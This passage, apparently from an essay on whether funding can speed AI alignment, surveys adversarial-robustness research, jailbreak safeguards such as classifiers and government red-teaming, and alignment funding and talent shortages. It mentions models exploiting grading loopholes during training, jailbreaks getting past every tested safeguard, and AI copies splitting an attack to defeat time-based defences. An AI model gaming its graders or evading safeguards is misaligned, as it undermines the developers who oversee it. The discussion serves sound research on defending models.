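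AI developers may have more freedom to redesign their systems than Microsoft had with its old login system, on which more than a billion customers depended. They train new models often and could adopt a better training method without replacing decades of old code. But nobody yet has a way of building models that prevents a whole class of bad intentions, as memory-safe languages prevent a whole class of software bugs. Until someone finds one, much of the money has to go towards finding individual faults, as it did in software before Rust.

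Some security methods can still help directly. An AI company can use isolation like seL4's to keep a model away from the internet, and better key management to stop thieves from copying it. It can pay for these measures now, with a reasonable idea of what it will get. But companies build capable models because they want to act on the models' advice, and a proof that a model is confined cannot show that its advice is honest.

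## Adversarial robustness: a decade of research on one alignment-like problem

A model is adversarially robust if it still behaves correctly on inputs chosen to make it fail. Researchers have worked on this problem for more than a decade. Unlike alignment researchers, they agreed early on how to measure progress, so their results show how much years of effort achieved on one machine-learning problem.

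Robustness also matters for alignment itself. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the research nonprofit FAR AI, points out that most alignment schemes depend on helper models to train or check a main model. Helpers that grade the main model's answers have to be robust, because a model in training readily learns to exploit loopholes in its grading.

### A small change to a picture

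The standard test uses CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour pictures of ten kinds of object and animal, such as ships, trucks and cats. An ordinary image classifier labels about 95% of the test pictures correctly. The tester may then raise or lower the brightness of each colour in each pixel by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. A person can usually still recognise what the altered picture shows, but the most damaging changes reduce the classifier's accuracy to zero.

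A model's robust accuracy is the share of pictures it still labels correctly after the tester's search. In the most successful defence, adversarial training, the developer also looks for damaging changes and trains the model on the altered pictures. In symbols, the developer looks for

min over θ of the average of [max over δ of L(f_θ(x + δ), y)].

Here x is a picture, y is its correct label, δ is a change within the limit, f_θ is the model with parameters θ, and L measures how wrong its answer is. Training searches for the worst change (the maximum) and tries to adjust θ so that even that change is harmless (the minimum).

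### More papers, slower gains

The computer security researcher Nicholas Carlini (2018) last updated his reading list on the subject in November 2019, when it linked to a fuller list of more than 1,000 papers. That list had 13,697 entries when updates stopped in September 2025, according to Waseda University's *New pages*. A group at Waseda then trained a program to continue the list, and by September 2026 it had found another 2,806 papers. The program may not include papers by the same criteria as Carlini, so the last figure is only a rough guide to growth.

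RobustBench, a public leaderboard, puts defences through the same set of attacks. Its CIFAR-10 records show how much robustness improved over the same period.

| Published | Best robust accuracy | Same model's accuracy on unaltered pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2018 | 44.04% | 87.14% |
| Mid-2019 | 54.92% | 87.11% |
| Late 2019 | 59.53% | 89.69% |
| October 2020 | 65.87% | 91.10% |
| March 2021 | 66.56% | 92.23% |
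| Mid-2023 | 70.69% | 93.25% |
| Late 2023 | 71.07% | 93.27% |
| Mid-2024 | 73.71% | 93.68% |

The record rose by 22 percentage points in less than three years, then by 8 in the next four. It was still 73.71% in April 2026.

Dividing papers by percentage points would be misleading, because many of the papers have nothing to do with CIFAR-10. Topics in August 2026 included malware detectors, robots and self-driving cars. Many researchers have also moved on to language models, which may help explain why nobody has set a new record since 2024. Still, the slowdown began while the field was growing fast.

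Some of the later gains also depended on progress elsewhere in AI. The model that held the record in mid-2023 was trained on 50 million extra pictures made by an image generator, and the 2024 record holder used 300 million. Robustness researchers could not have bought generated pictures of that quality in 2018, because nobody had yet built generators that could make them.

A score of 74% is a great improvement on zero, but it does not make a system secure, because an attacker may need only one success, as with JPMorgan's overlooked server. In *The Adversarial Mind*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Carlini said that an attacker facing a model with 70% robust accuracy can try four times and will probably succeed once. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76%.

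### Defences that failed a second test

Much of the field's effort went into defences that did not work. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) reported that other researchers soon found the tests behind most proposed defences to be incorrect or incomplete. In *yet another broken defense*, Carlini counted more than 30 published defences that he had broken. His 2019 talk *Making and Measuring Progress in Adversarial Machine Learning* listed defences from leading conferences, marked one after another as broken, and asked whether the field had made any progress.

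Such mistakes are easy to make because a robustness test can prove only that a defence fails. If a test finds no damaging change to the input, that may mean only that nobody skilled tried hard enough. Every robust accuracy is therefore an upper limit, which a better search may lower. Researchers testing their own defences also have little reason to search hard, since breaking them would leave nothing to publish.

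RobustBench shows how far scores can fall. Two defences from leading conferences in 2019 and 2020 keep less than 0.3% accuracy under its standard attacks. A 2021 defence added to an existing model seemed to raise its robust accuracy from 66.56% to 71.28%, easily a record at the time. Stronger tests lowered that figure to 64.20%, below the model's original score. Similarly, in 2024, an addition to the current record holder seemed to raise its accuracy to 75.28%. The best estimate for that combination is now 73.10%, so there is no sign that the addition helped.

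Extra money does little good if researchers can't tell which results are real. Suppose they propose 100 defences, of which five work, and a weak test passes all five along with 60 that don't. Then 12 of every 13 apparent successes are false. Doubling the number of researchers doubles the number of apparent successes, but 12 in 13 are still false. If a stricter test passed the five working defences and only five of the others, half the apparent successes would be real, without any new defences. Later researchers would also be less likely to build on false results.

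The field eventually paid more attention to testing. In 2020, "RobustBench" noted that there were already more than 2,000 papers but it was still unclear which approaches really worked. The benchmark's standard attacks made defences much easier to compare, but it had to limit the kinds of defence it accepted because no fixed set of attacks can fairly test every design.

In *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, a talk to alignment researchers, Carlini later called his field a "cautionary tale" about where theirs might be in ten years. He said he was probably among the people in the room who knew least about alignment, but his warning doesn't depend on that expertise. Robustness researchers fooled themselves for years even though they had an exact definition of success, which alignment researchers lack.

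### Buying robustness with computing power

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, tested directly whether more scale could solve the CIFAR-10 problem. Working at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American government laboratory, they trained models of many sizes on between 5 million and 100 million pictures, nearly all of them synthetic. They then fitted a scaling law, a formula that predicts how a model's errors fall as it grows:

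loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E.

N is the number of parameters in the model, D is the number of training pictures, and the researchers estimated the other terms from their results. A larger model shrinks A/N^α and more pictures shrink B/D^β, but neither changes E, the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and pictures. Better synthetic pictures lower both B and E, so the researchers also estimated what would happen if the pictures were as good as real ones.

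According to the formula, the model that set the mid-2023 record was too large and had been trained on too few images. Bartoldson and colleagues therefore trained a model less than a third of the size, using the same amount of computing power, and scored 71.59%, compared with 70.69% for the earlier model. With more computing power, they reached 73.71%, the current record.

Even with unlimited pictures of perfect quality, they expected robust accuracy to level off at around 90%, which is roughly their estimate of human performance. Getting close to that level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 advanced chips. At an assumed $2 per chip per hour, that would cost about $1.3 trillion for a system that sorts tiny pictures into ten categories. Their best model used more than 10²¹ operations, so each further tenfold increase in computing would add only about two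 percentage points on average.

The $1.3 trillion figure is a rough estimate, because the formula extrapolates far beyond any experiment and assumes that methods stay the same. Bartoldson and colleagues concluded that the field needs more efficient algorithms and better model designs, which could make the estimate obsolete. Their conclusion gives some support to people who think alignment is short of ideas. But the researchers needed money for hundreds of training runs to find out how little scale alone would do, and this helped them see where ideas were needed.

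The researchers also found a flaw in the benchmark. Three members of the team looked at the 2,629 altered pictures that their best model had misclassified, and often got them wrong too. Some changes had left no recognisable object or made one object look like another. If people can correctly label every picture that the model got right, they would score about 90% on average across the whole test, close to the predicted limit for models.

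The team judged 727 of the pictures invalid because they no longer fitted their labels. Removing them raises the model's score to 79.49% and the human score to 96.46%. The gap stays at about 17 points, so the invalid pictures explain why nobody could score 100% but not why models do worse than people. The human figures are rough because the three raters were all members of the team and looked only at pictures chosen to fool a model.

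Later work has not closed the gap, and robust models also still make more mistakes on ordinary pictures. In *VanillaBench* (2026), robust CIFAR-10 models scored 82% to 94% on unaltered pictures, while an ordinary reference model scored 99.44%. Even the best robust model made about ten times as many mistakes as the ordinary one, and a substantial penalty remained between models of the same design. Some robust models did match the ordinary one in a version of the test with a different limit on the adversarial changes. Judging by the title of *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026), researchers still treat the wider problem as open.

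### From pictures to language models

*Position* (Rando, Zhang, Carlini and a colleague, 2025) argues that language models have made the field's problems harder to define, solve and evaluate. It warns that another decade of work may produce little meaningful progress.

An attack on an image classifier succeeds if a small change to the picture produces the wrong label, while an attack on a chatbot succeeds if it produces a "harmful" answer. Because "harmful" has no formal definition and the attacker can type anything, developers can't specify the worst case and train against it, as they do in adversarial training for image classifiers. Automatic searches find failures in image classifiers better than people do, but Rando and colleagues report that human experts still beat automatic searches on language models. A developer whose automatic search finds nothing therefore has only weak evidence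 that the model is robust.

The goal of machine unlearning has changed. Researchers once wanted to remove the influence of a single training example, so that a model would behave as if it had never seen it. That goal is precisely defined, and some methods achieve it exactly. Developers now want to remove all dangerous knowledge of a subject, such as biological weapons, while keeping the ordinary biology, but nobody can say precisely where one ends and the other begins. Even when a model can no longer produce the dangerous information, it may still contain it.

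Testing has become harder as well. Researchers often ask another language model to judge whether an answer is harmful. If the defence includes a filter that resembles the judge, both may miss the same harmful answers, and the defence will get a nearly perfect score. A defence can also look safe by making a model refuse everything, so testers have to measure whether the model is still useful across an open-ended range of tasks. Companies often update their models without announcing it, which can make earlier tests impossible to repeat.

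Rando and colleagues consider the reply that preventing harmful answers should be easier than labelling pictures, because a chatbot can refuse, whereas a classifier has to find the right label. They respond that there are many ways to express the same dangerous knowledge, so it is hard to show that a model will never reveal it. They also consider the reply that newer models are plainly harder to attack. They accept that this may be true of typical attacks, but say that protection against the worst ones has barely improved.

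Rando and colleagues recommend that scientists work on narrow, exactly defined problems, and argue that a field unable to solve those has little hope with vaguer ones. But this argument holds only if the aim is a guarantee. A company might protect its users fairly well without one by making attacks slow and expensive, much as a bank does. Rando and colleagues agree that such layers of protection have clear benefits, but worry that outsiders can't properly test defences that are complicated and secret.

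### Safeguards that take hours to defeat

Anthropic's work on classifiers is among the best evidence that money can slow attacks. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes separate models trained to detect jailbreaks, which are attempts to get around a chatbot's safety rules. Researchers list which kinds of content are harmful and which are acceptable, then use the list to generate many training examples. One classifier checks what the user types, and another checks the answer as the chatbot writes it. If a new danger appears, the researchers can update the list and generate new examples.

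Outside testers spent an estimated 3,000 hours attacking an early version. None found a universal jailbreak (a single method that works on most forbidden requests) that got answers as detailed as an unprotected model's. But that version refused too many harmless requests to be practical. An improved version raised the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by only 0.38 percentage points, and increased the cost of running the model by about 24%. When Anthropic invited the public to attack the improved classifiers in February 2025, a few people got past all of them within a week.

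*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) presents a more efficient system, which runs its demanding check only on exchanges that a quick check has flagged. Suppose the quick check adds 2% to the computation needed for an answer, the demanding one adds 50%, and the quick check flags 4% of exchanges. The total extra computation is then 2% plus 4% of 50%, or 4%. The new classifiers also assess each answer together with the conversation that led to it, and some use signals from inside the chatbot. Anthropic's researchers conclude that the system is robust and efficient enough for everyday use, though they were evaluating their own company's product.

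Independent tests have found a similar trend. The UK government's AI Security Institute tests models from several companies. The time its experts needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours between one generation of models and the next, about a 40-fold increase, according to *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. But they still found a way around the safeguards of every system they tested. The abilities that these safeguards are meant to restrict are also growing, and the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that performance in some areas was doubling every eight months.

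In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the institute's work, Xander Davies (2025) reported that the time needed to jailbreak some models rose from ten minutes to seven hours within six months. More capable models were not reliably harder to jailbreak, since differences in capability accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in resistance. He credited the gains to companies' investment in engineering. This is unusually direct evidence that safety spending can make a difference, and that companies would not have got the same protection by waiting for better models.

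Companies got this protection only where they chose to spend. Requests related to biological weapons took about five hours to get past the safeguards, while some other harmful requests took ten minutes. Davies also found that the time varied between companies, from around 30 minutes for some models to around five hours for others. The companies have not published what they spent, so nobody can work out how much an extra hour of protection costs.

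The value of making an attack take an extra hour depends on who is attacking. Seven hours of an expert's time, at an assumed $200 an hour, costs $1,400. That would deter most casual users but not a well-funded group, and anyone who finds a universal jailbreak can share it. But a longer attack also gives the company more time to notice it and close the account.

### What a larger budget might have bought

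Defenders of larger alignment budgets can reply that robustness was a small academic field, so its slow progress is weak evidence of what an AI company could achieve. The difference in scale is large. Bartoldson and colleagues' best model took more than 10²¹ operations to train. Llama 7B, a small language model from 2023, took about 4 × 10²², up to 40 times as much. This estimate uses the standard formula of six operations per parameter for each word or word fragment of training text. Academics also struggle to do rigorous experiments on the largest models. To study how tampering with training data affects a model, for example, they may need to retrain it from scratch, and Rando and colleagues note that a single run can cost millions of dollars.

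The reply is most convincing about testing. Independent experts could have broken many of the failed defences before publication if somebody had paid them to try. If developing a defence cost $500,000 and a serious outside attack on it cost $50,000, attacking every defence would add a tenth to the field's costs and could expose most of the false successes. AI companies now pay for this kind of testing, and the Security Institute also does it with public money. Both can retest a safeguard after the company changes it.

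The reply is weaker on guarantees. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that matching human performance on CIFAR-10 by scale alone would take about 50,000 times the computing power that outsiders think went into training GPT-4, so even an AI company would need better ideas. AI companies have large budgets, yet the Security Institute has found a way past every safeguard it has tested. More money has made safeguards take longer to break, which helps against people who give up or get caught, but nobody has yet shown that it can buy a system that withstands every attack.

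A delay could be much less useful if the attacker were an AI system. If a thousand copies of the system could divide a seven-hour search between them, they would finish it in about 25 seconds. Developers might slow the copies down or limit how many run at once. But if they rely on a safeguard to contain a system more capable than people, they need to know how long it would hold against that system, and they can't learn that from tests with human attackers.

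## What funders, managers and researchers say is scarce

The people who fund and run alignment organisations can describe what those organisations lack today, which the histories of biomedicine, security and robustness can't show. Their answers have changed several times since 2021.

### When money was short

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz has advised the Survival and Flourishing Fund on its grants three times. He writes in *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* that he struggled to find applications worth backing in 2021, but found plenty in 2024 and even more in 2025, when many good organisations were outgrowing what the fund could give them.

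John Wentworth described a similar change in July 2023, in *Alignment Grantmaking is Funding-Limited Right Now*. For years, grantmakers had told him that they had more money than good projects, but within a month or two this had reversed. He heard that one new grant programme had received far more promising applications than it could fund, and that the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes many small grants, had run short of money. Wentworth was not a grantmaker and was passing on casual conversations. He also had a grant from the Long-Term Future Fund, though someone from the fund confirmed in a comment on his post that it could use more money.

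One commenter blamed the shortage of money on the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX in November 2022. FTX's founders had given generously and drawn many people into the field, and those people then had to look for money elsewhere. But even in 2023, staff at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) told another commenter that they had too few qualified grantmakers to hand out money fast enough.

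Both reports could be true, because funders made grants of very different sizes. By one commenter's count, Open Philanthropy made 53 AI safety grants in 2022, averaging about $1.3 million, while the Long-Term Future Fund made 135, averaging about $38,000. If a small grant takes almost as long to check as a large one, a funder with little staff time will prefer large grants. Money may then be plentiful for established organisations but scarce for individuals.

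Wentworth thought grants for training and recruiting junior people made much less sense while money was short. That was reasonable advice for 2023, but funders who respond only to the current shortage can make a later one worse. Anyone who began training in 2023 would have had three years' experience by 2026, when employers badly wanted experienced people.

### Too many applicants and too few hires

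In the last quarter of 2025, MATS Research, which runs the mentoring programme mentioned earlier, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. They described a severe shortage of senior researchers who could supervise others. Even an organisation with money to hire may have nobody to supervise new staff, so it hires only people who can work almost alone.

John Teichman, who did the interviews, reported his overall impressions and did not count answers. MATS chose which organisations to approach, and it has a stake in the subject because it trains researchers and solicits donations for that work. Still, MATS trains mostly junior researchers, so it gains little by reporting that employers can't absorb them, which makes the finding more believable.

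*Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, a review written in spring 2026, reports that many research fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants, yet many also take fewer people than they have room for. Openings for generalists, who run an organisation's operations or recruit people to the field, seem to attract hundreds of applicants each, almost none of whom satisfy the employer.

A surplus of applicants and a shortage of hires can exist together partly because a fellowship lasts months and a job lasts years. Suppose one person can supervise four others at a time, and 2,250 fellows, the middle of the range projected for 2026, attend three-month programmes spread evenly over the year. About 560 fellows are then in training at any moment, and they need 140 mentors. If all 2,250 then took jobs, they would need about 560 supervisors, which is nearly the size of the whole technical field in the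 incomplete September 2025 headcount. Some fellows will need little supervision or will leave the field, but programmes can still train newcomers much faster than organisations can employ them.

Employers also struggle to tell which applicants are good. Suppose 1,000 people apply and 100 of them would do well. If interviewers pass 80% of the suitable people and 20% of the others, 80 suitable and 180 unsuitable people get through, so fewer than a third of those who pass would do well. Trusted colleagues might also recommend 80% of the suitable people but only 2% of the others. Then 80 of the 98 people they recommend, or 82%, would do well. A manager who has only an interview to go on and no time to correct a bad hire may sensibly leave the job empty.

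The managers MATS interviewed rely most on having worked with a candidate, or on the word of someone they trust. They may not be able to tell whether an applicant from outside their circle is capable, and doubling the number of applicants would not help.

Better information about candidates might help and would be cheap. Some people MATS interviewed wanted mentors to fill in a standard assessment of each fellow. Some suggested four-week work trials, which could screen four or five times as many people as a fellowship but would produce less research. Others wanted longer trials, because three months is often too short to show whether somebody can work independently.

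Some people still enter the field despite the shortage of supervisors. MATS says that 80% of the fellows it trained before 2025 went on to work on AI safety, and that 10% founded an organisation. But those fellows finished before the large classes of 2026, and MATS's prestige may help its graduates find jobs more easily than most applicants.

Some large organisations told MATS that they could supervise more people but that internal headcount rules stopped them from hiring. AI companies also need engineers who can put a safety method into a commercial model without making it worse at coding or following instructions. They fill most of these jobs with their own engineers, who already know the systems, so a research fellowship is a poor route to one.

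AI tools may be making experience more valuable. Managers told MATS that senior engineers get much more out of coding agents than junior engineers, who often accept bad code without noticing. They expected to need fewer people for junior technical work within two to five years. Senior researchers might get more done this year by directing agents instead of junior staff, but junior staff would then have fewer chances to gain the experience that could make them supervisors.

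### Are grantmakers the bottleneck?

In May 2026 Luke Muehlhauser, a managing director at Coefficient Giving, argued that most of the money intended for AI safety was held up because very few people could investigate projects. In 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety*, he estimated that a new grantmaker at Coefficient Giving would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year and might direct more than $100 million. If Coefficient Giving hired one person fewer, that money would usually sit in an account for another year.

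Muehlhauser was writing a job advertisement, so he had a reason to make the work sound important. But he also wrote that Coefficient Giving routinely hired fewer people than it planned to and had just extended the deadline because too few people had applied.

The blogger Scott Alexander was not convinced. He said he could immediately name five organisations that could each put another $10 million to good use, including MATS and METR, which measures what AI systems can do. Alexander has sometimes advised the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose temporary advisers spend a month or two reviewing applications, then direct millions of dollars to groups like these. He argued that either this approach works and Coefficient Giving could use it too, or grantmaking is too hard to do well that quickly and the Survival and Flourishing Fund should stop.

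Muehlhauser replied that a good organisation might want more money for several reasons. It might be looking for other funders to avoid depending on Coefficient Giving. It might be able to do some good with the money, but not enough to meet Coefficient Giving's standard. It might have found new uses for money soon after receiving a grant, and his staff could not reassess every grantee every few months. Or it might be waiting in the queue.

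Of these problems, only the waiting and the lack of second looks come from a shortage of staff. An organisation that wants independent funders needs money from outside Coefficient Giving, which more grantmakers there could not supply. If an organisation falls below the funding standard, the disagreement is about how much good the next dollar would do.

The five organisations could together use $50 million, about as much as Muehlhauser expected a single new grantmaker to move in a year. Alexander was therefore right that a funder could give away a useful amount quickly by giving more to groups it already knew. But $50 million is about 5% of what Coefficient Giving expects to commit in 2026, and the same groups could not keep using more if they also lacked supervisors. Muehlhauser expected his new staff to spend most of their time on slower work, such as deciding which organisations the field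 lacked and finding people to start them.

Some funders have few staff for the amount of money they give. The *ai safety funder bulletin* lists 70 full-time staff working on AI safety at Coefficient Giving, 13 at Longview Philanthropy and two at the OpenAI Foundation. Expected giving in 2026 is about $14 million per staff member at Coefficient Giving, $27 million at Longview and $125 million at the OpenAI Foundation. Two people could give away $250 million by making a few very large grants or relying on someone else's judgement, but they could not closely examine hundreds of small projects.

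Such ratios do not prove that there are too few grantmakers. One of Muehlhauser's colleagues pointed out that the number of grantmakers should be compared with the number of people who could do useful work if funded. Nobody knows how many such people there are, and the number of rejected fellowship applicants gives only a rough idea.

Funders have found ways to do more with the staff they have. A typical grant at Coefficient Giving now needs active approval from only one person besides its main investigator. Coefficient Giving approved $10 million for an institute led by the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman 12 days after their first conversation. It also makes larger grants, and more than half of all its grants above $20 million for AI safety, biosecurity and similar risks date from 2026. It still says that staff time is the main thing stopping it from doing more. Donors who lack staff can also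 use Lightcone Commons, which lets them rely on outside evaluators and share the cost of a project with other donors.

Hiring grantmakers is difficult but possible. *Talent Constraints* reports that Longview went from four grantmakers to ten in a year, and that Coefficient Giving's technical team tripled. Experienced people are hard to hire because they already have important jobs in the field, so making one a grantmaker may take a supervisor away from research. Muehlhauser said several of his best hires had come straight from university or graduate school. But he could take on only so many before he needed more managers, so grantmaking teams are short of supervisors too.

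### Founders and unusual ideas

In September 2026 Coefficient Giving began a public search for people to start new AI safety organisations. It calls top talent "the bottleneck to progress" on its *Project Tailwind* page. Founders can get up to $2 million to develop an idea and up to $20 million to build an organisation, according to *Open Thread 451* on Alexander's blog, Astral Codex Ten. Coefficient Giving also employs scouts to look for founders and pays a bounty to anyone who refers a successful one.

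These offers are stronger evidence than an interview because they cost money. A funder whose main problem was a lack of cash would not pay people to bring it more applicants. But the offers show only that Coefficient Giving wants founders it has not found, not that capable founders are rare. *Talent Constraints* found no solid data either way. It suggested that the field may discourage founders by giving researchers more status for less risk.

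Muehlhauser has said that funders get no promising applications for most of the work they would like to see. Similarly, Peter Favaloro had said earlier that he had found surprisingly few excellent projects ready to fund. One would also expect this if good people proposed only what they thought a funder would accept.

The researcher Dan Braun thinks incentives of this kind affect research itself. In *Dan Braun's Shortform* (2026), he wished the typical AI safety researcher would choose much more ambitious problems, and said that jobs and funding reward people for not doing so. Buck Shlegeris, who leads the research group Redwood Research, only partly agreed. He was glad people had tried the ambitious theoretical work at the Alignment Research Center, but he thought the effort to reverse-engineer neural networks had probably been bad for the field, because the people doing it could have done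 something more useful. A funder who wanted to reward ambition would have to decide which of these projects to repeat, and experienced researchers disagree about that.

Vacancies are a poor guide to whether the field lacks ideas. Most of the technical employers MATS spoke to wanted people who could quickly run experiments within an existing research programme. MATS thought that people who could set new directions might be worth more, and most of the technical organisations it interviewed expected to value them more within two years. Someone with a new way of framing the alignment problem may not fit any current vacancy, so the field could be badly short of ideas even if no manager reports trouble filling a job.

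New organisations also have to survive if the money stops. Austin Chen runs Manifund, a funding platform that mostly supports AI safety projects. In a 2025 talk, *How to spend 100x more on safety*, he predicted the wave of donations that funders now expect. His list *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (November 2026) begins with the chance that leading AI companies lose about 80% of their value or revenue within two years. One of about five people he consulted passed on an AI model's estimate of 10%, but would have guessed higher. Chen suspects that older donors' fortunes also depend heavily on AI, so they might be unable to fill the gap.

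Another person replied that losing the money might not matter much, because funding would be worth less after an AI crash. That could be right if progress towards dangerous systems also slowed. But a founder who had hired 40 people expecting further grants would still face the problem that NIH laboratories faced when their budgets stopped growing.

### In China, people wait for money

Independent safety work in China has almost no money, according to ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy. Its writer met many talented people in Beijing who wanted to work on AI safety full-time but had nowhere to do it, apart from some poorly funded doctoral places and a handful of jobs. Graduates there may have no organisation to apply to, which is a different problem from the trouble they might have finding a supervisor in San Francisco.

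Wealth alone doesn't explain this. American billionaires have about four times as much money as Chinese billionaires, but American charities receive about 27 times as much in donations as Chinese charities. Most Chinese giving comes from companies, and much of it goes to health and education. A 2016 law places charitable work under the leadership of the Communist Party, which leaves little room for an independent foundation with its own views on AI policy.

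Foreign donors can't easily make up the difference. Another law from 2016 requires foreign nonprofits to register an office or work through an approved Chinese partner, and the public security authorities oversee the system. Many Chinese nonprofits once got 80% to 90% of their money from abroad, but within a few years of the law they were getting the same share from inside China.

Most of the work therefore happens in state-backed institutions. The Shanghai AI Lab accounts for roughly one in ten papers in a database of Chinese research on the safety of advanced AI, though it also builds increasingly capable models. In February 2025 China launched a counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) took this as a sign that official discussion of catastrophic risks was becoming more concrete. According to ChinaTalk, the new body is a network of people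 employed elsewhere and has no budget of its own.

ChinaTalk's account relies partly on one writer's acquaintances and on private conversations, and technical safety research in China is still growing. But if the account is broadly right, an extra dollar could help a young researcher in Beijing far more than one in San Francisco, provided someone found a legal way to send it.

There are smaller differences among Western organisations. In the same September post, Alexander wrote that billionaires had covered most of the obvious causes, but that some partisan groups and political candidates could not accept some kinds of institutional money and needed small donors. A reader of *Talent Constraints* complained that most fellowships and jobs are in the United States and Europe, and that the few open to everyone are for technical people. Someone who can't get a visa has little chance of filling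 a job in California, even if talent is scarce there.

### Few independent witnesses

Reports of these shortages agree more than independent reports would. *Talent Constraints* relies heavily on MATS and on grantmakers at Coefficient Giving, as its author acknowledges. The author had also been involved in AI safety for only four months. 80,000 Hours says that several funders worry about finding enough staff, but its article draws on interviews with Coefficient Giving's staff. The article discloses that Coefficient Giving is 80,000 Hours' main funder and the writer's former employer. Coefficient Giving also funds MATS. The reports may still be true, but all three may reflect the opinions of the same few people.

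People also report the shortage they see in their own job. Suppose a project waits three months for a grant, six months for a research lead and one month for computing time. The grantmaker sees unread applications, the manager an empty post and the engineer a queue for chips, and all three shortages are real. If the waits come one after another, halving the wait for a grant cuts the total from ten months to eight and a half. If the search for a lead can begin before the grant arrives, faster grantmaking may not speed up the project at all.

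Predictions about future shortages are even harder to judge. When a reader asked whether anyone had checked how accurate MATS's similar 2024 report had proved, Teichman said he had not formally assessed it but that it seemed right about the general direction.

None of these sources measured how much research, or how much good research, an extra supervisor or grantmaker would produce. Fellowships could answer part of this question. Some reject applicants who meet their standard because they have no room. If a fellowship chose among those applicants by lottery, it could compare the winners with the losers a few years later to see how much difference its training made. Similarly, a funder could choose at random which of several equally good teams get money for an extra supervisor. Someone would still have to judge the research, but could do so without knowing who had won.

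### What money can ease soon, and what takes longer

Money can relieve some of these shortages within a year or two. A team that lacks computing power can rent it, and an organisation that loses people to AI companies can raise pay. Employers can hire accountants and lawyers who know nothing about AI safety. Security specialists are also available outside the field, and they are in demand. *Talent Constraints* cites an analysis in which nearly half of the AI company jobs on 80,000 Hours' job board required security skills.

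Some shortages may exist mainly because employers look in too few places. *Talent Constraints* said that almost no groups outside the AI safety community had experience building a field. A reader replied that the environmental, labour and health movements had been doing this work for decades and employed tens of thousands of people. Some of these people would need to learn a lot about AI first, but a funder could pay for a year of learning.

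Supervisors take longer to train. Suppose a field has 100 of them, each supervising four junior researchers for four years, and a quarter of the juniors then become supervisors. The field gains 100 supervisors in four years, or about 19% a year if no supervisors leave. If better pay and longer contracts persuaded enough juniors to stay that half became supervisors, the field would gain 200, or about 32% a year. Money makes a large difference in this example, but very little in the first year. A funder in a hurry could try to recruit people who already lead teams in other fields, though Myers found that getting scientists to change direction is expensive.

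Research taste may take the longest to acquire, and the people MATS interviewed thought it was perhaps the most important skill and the hardest to develop. Researchers presumably develop it by choosing problems, seeing the results and choosing again. More computing power can let them see the results of ten projects in the time two used to take, but this improves their judgement only about questions that experiments can answer.

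## Funded attempts on alignment itself

A finished programme gives better evidence of shortages than the impressions of people in the field, because it shows what ran out first. A few organisations have had substantial funding for the part of alignment that engineers cannot fix by retraining today's models. Their budgets range from $274,000 for a prize contest to $160 million for a new institute. Some of these attempts have ended, and others began only in 2026.

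### MIRI's search for new foundations

When Yudkowsky founded MIRI with Brian and Sabine Atkins in 2000, they wanted to build smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible and assumed that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Yudkowsky later decided that this was completely wrong, and the institute turned to alignment around 2003, according to MIRI's account of its history. In 2017 it started a new, engineering-heavy research programme, and it expected to have about 20 researchers by early 2020.

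Through this programme, MIRI looked for a different way to build powerful AI, one that would let people follow the system's reasoning. Developers today train a network by gradient descent, which adjusts its parameters a little at a time to reduce its errors. The result often works well, but nobody designed its reasoning or fully understands it. MIRI kept most of its work on the programme private because it worried that the ideas might help somebody build dangerous AI sooner.

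MIRI was not short of money in 2020. Its *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) described its funding situation as good, and the institute did not run a winter fundraiser. It expected to spend slightly over $7.4 million that year, more than planned, mainly because it moved staff during the pandemic. Open Philanthropy alone had given it $4.38 million.

In the same update, Nate Soares wrote that the 2017 programme had "largely failed". He meant that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in the programme to keep it as their main work. Progress was too slow for the time they thought was left, so they preferred to look for something more likely to succeed. Soares did not know whether the team had carried out the project badly, the subject was too hard, or the underlying theory was wrong.

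A donor would act very differently depending on which of those explanations was right. Better management might fix a badly run project, and more people or more years might be enough for a hard subject, but no budget would make a wrong theory work. Soares could not tell which explanation was right even though he had led the work. Outsiders had much less to go on because MIRI had not published the work, and other researchers could not learn where the approach had failed.

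MIRI published some smaller theoretical projects. In one, Scott Garrabrant developed a way to describe an agent without assuming where the agent ends and its surroundings begin. In another, Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel studied how to reason when the truth may not be among the possibilities being considered. MIRI valued such work because it thought conceptual bottlenecks often hold research back.

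After two more years of looking for a better plan, MIRI made public communication and policy change its new top priority, according to its *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024). It had become more pessimistic about anyone solving alignment in time, and more hopeful that governments might agree to stop the most advanced AI development for a very long time. Malo Bourgon, its chief executive, wrote that policymakers and the public had taken the danger more seriously in 2023 than MIRI expected. MIRI continued to fund some technical research.

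One dissenter at MIRI thought the institute was better at research than at public campaigning, and wanted it to hire more people for experiments and help write safety standards. A reader predicted that the change would win little political influence but discourage people from doing technical work. By the end of 2024 MIRI had about two years of funding in reserve, so a lack of money does not explain the change.

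MIRI's record shows that a well-funded team can run out of approaches it believes in. It is weaker evidence about what money could do for the whole field. If only one approach in 50 works, a team that tries one has a 98% chance of failing. In 2020 MIRI itself considered housing a more varied set of projects, and a richer funder could have paid for many teams with different ideas, though someone would still have had to come up with those ideas.

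### A prize for getting a model to report what it knows

In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) paid strangers to work on a single problem, "eliciting latent knowledge", which is the one Wentworth's Alice gives up on.

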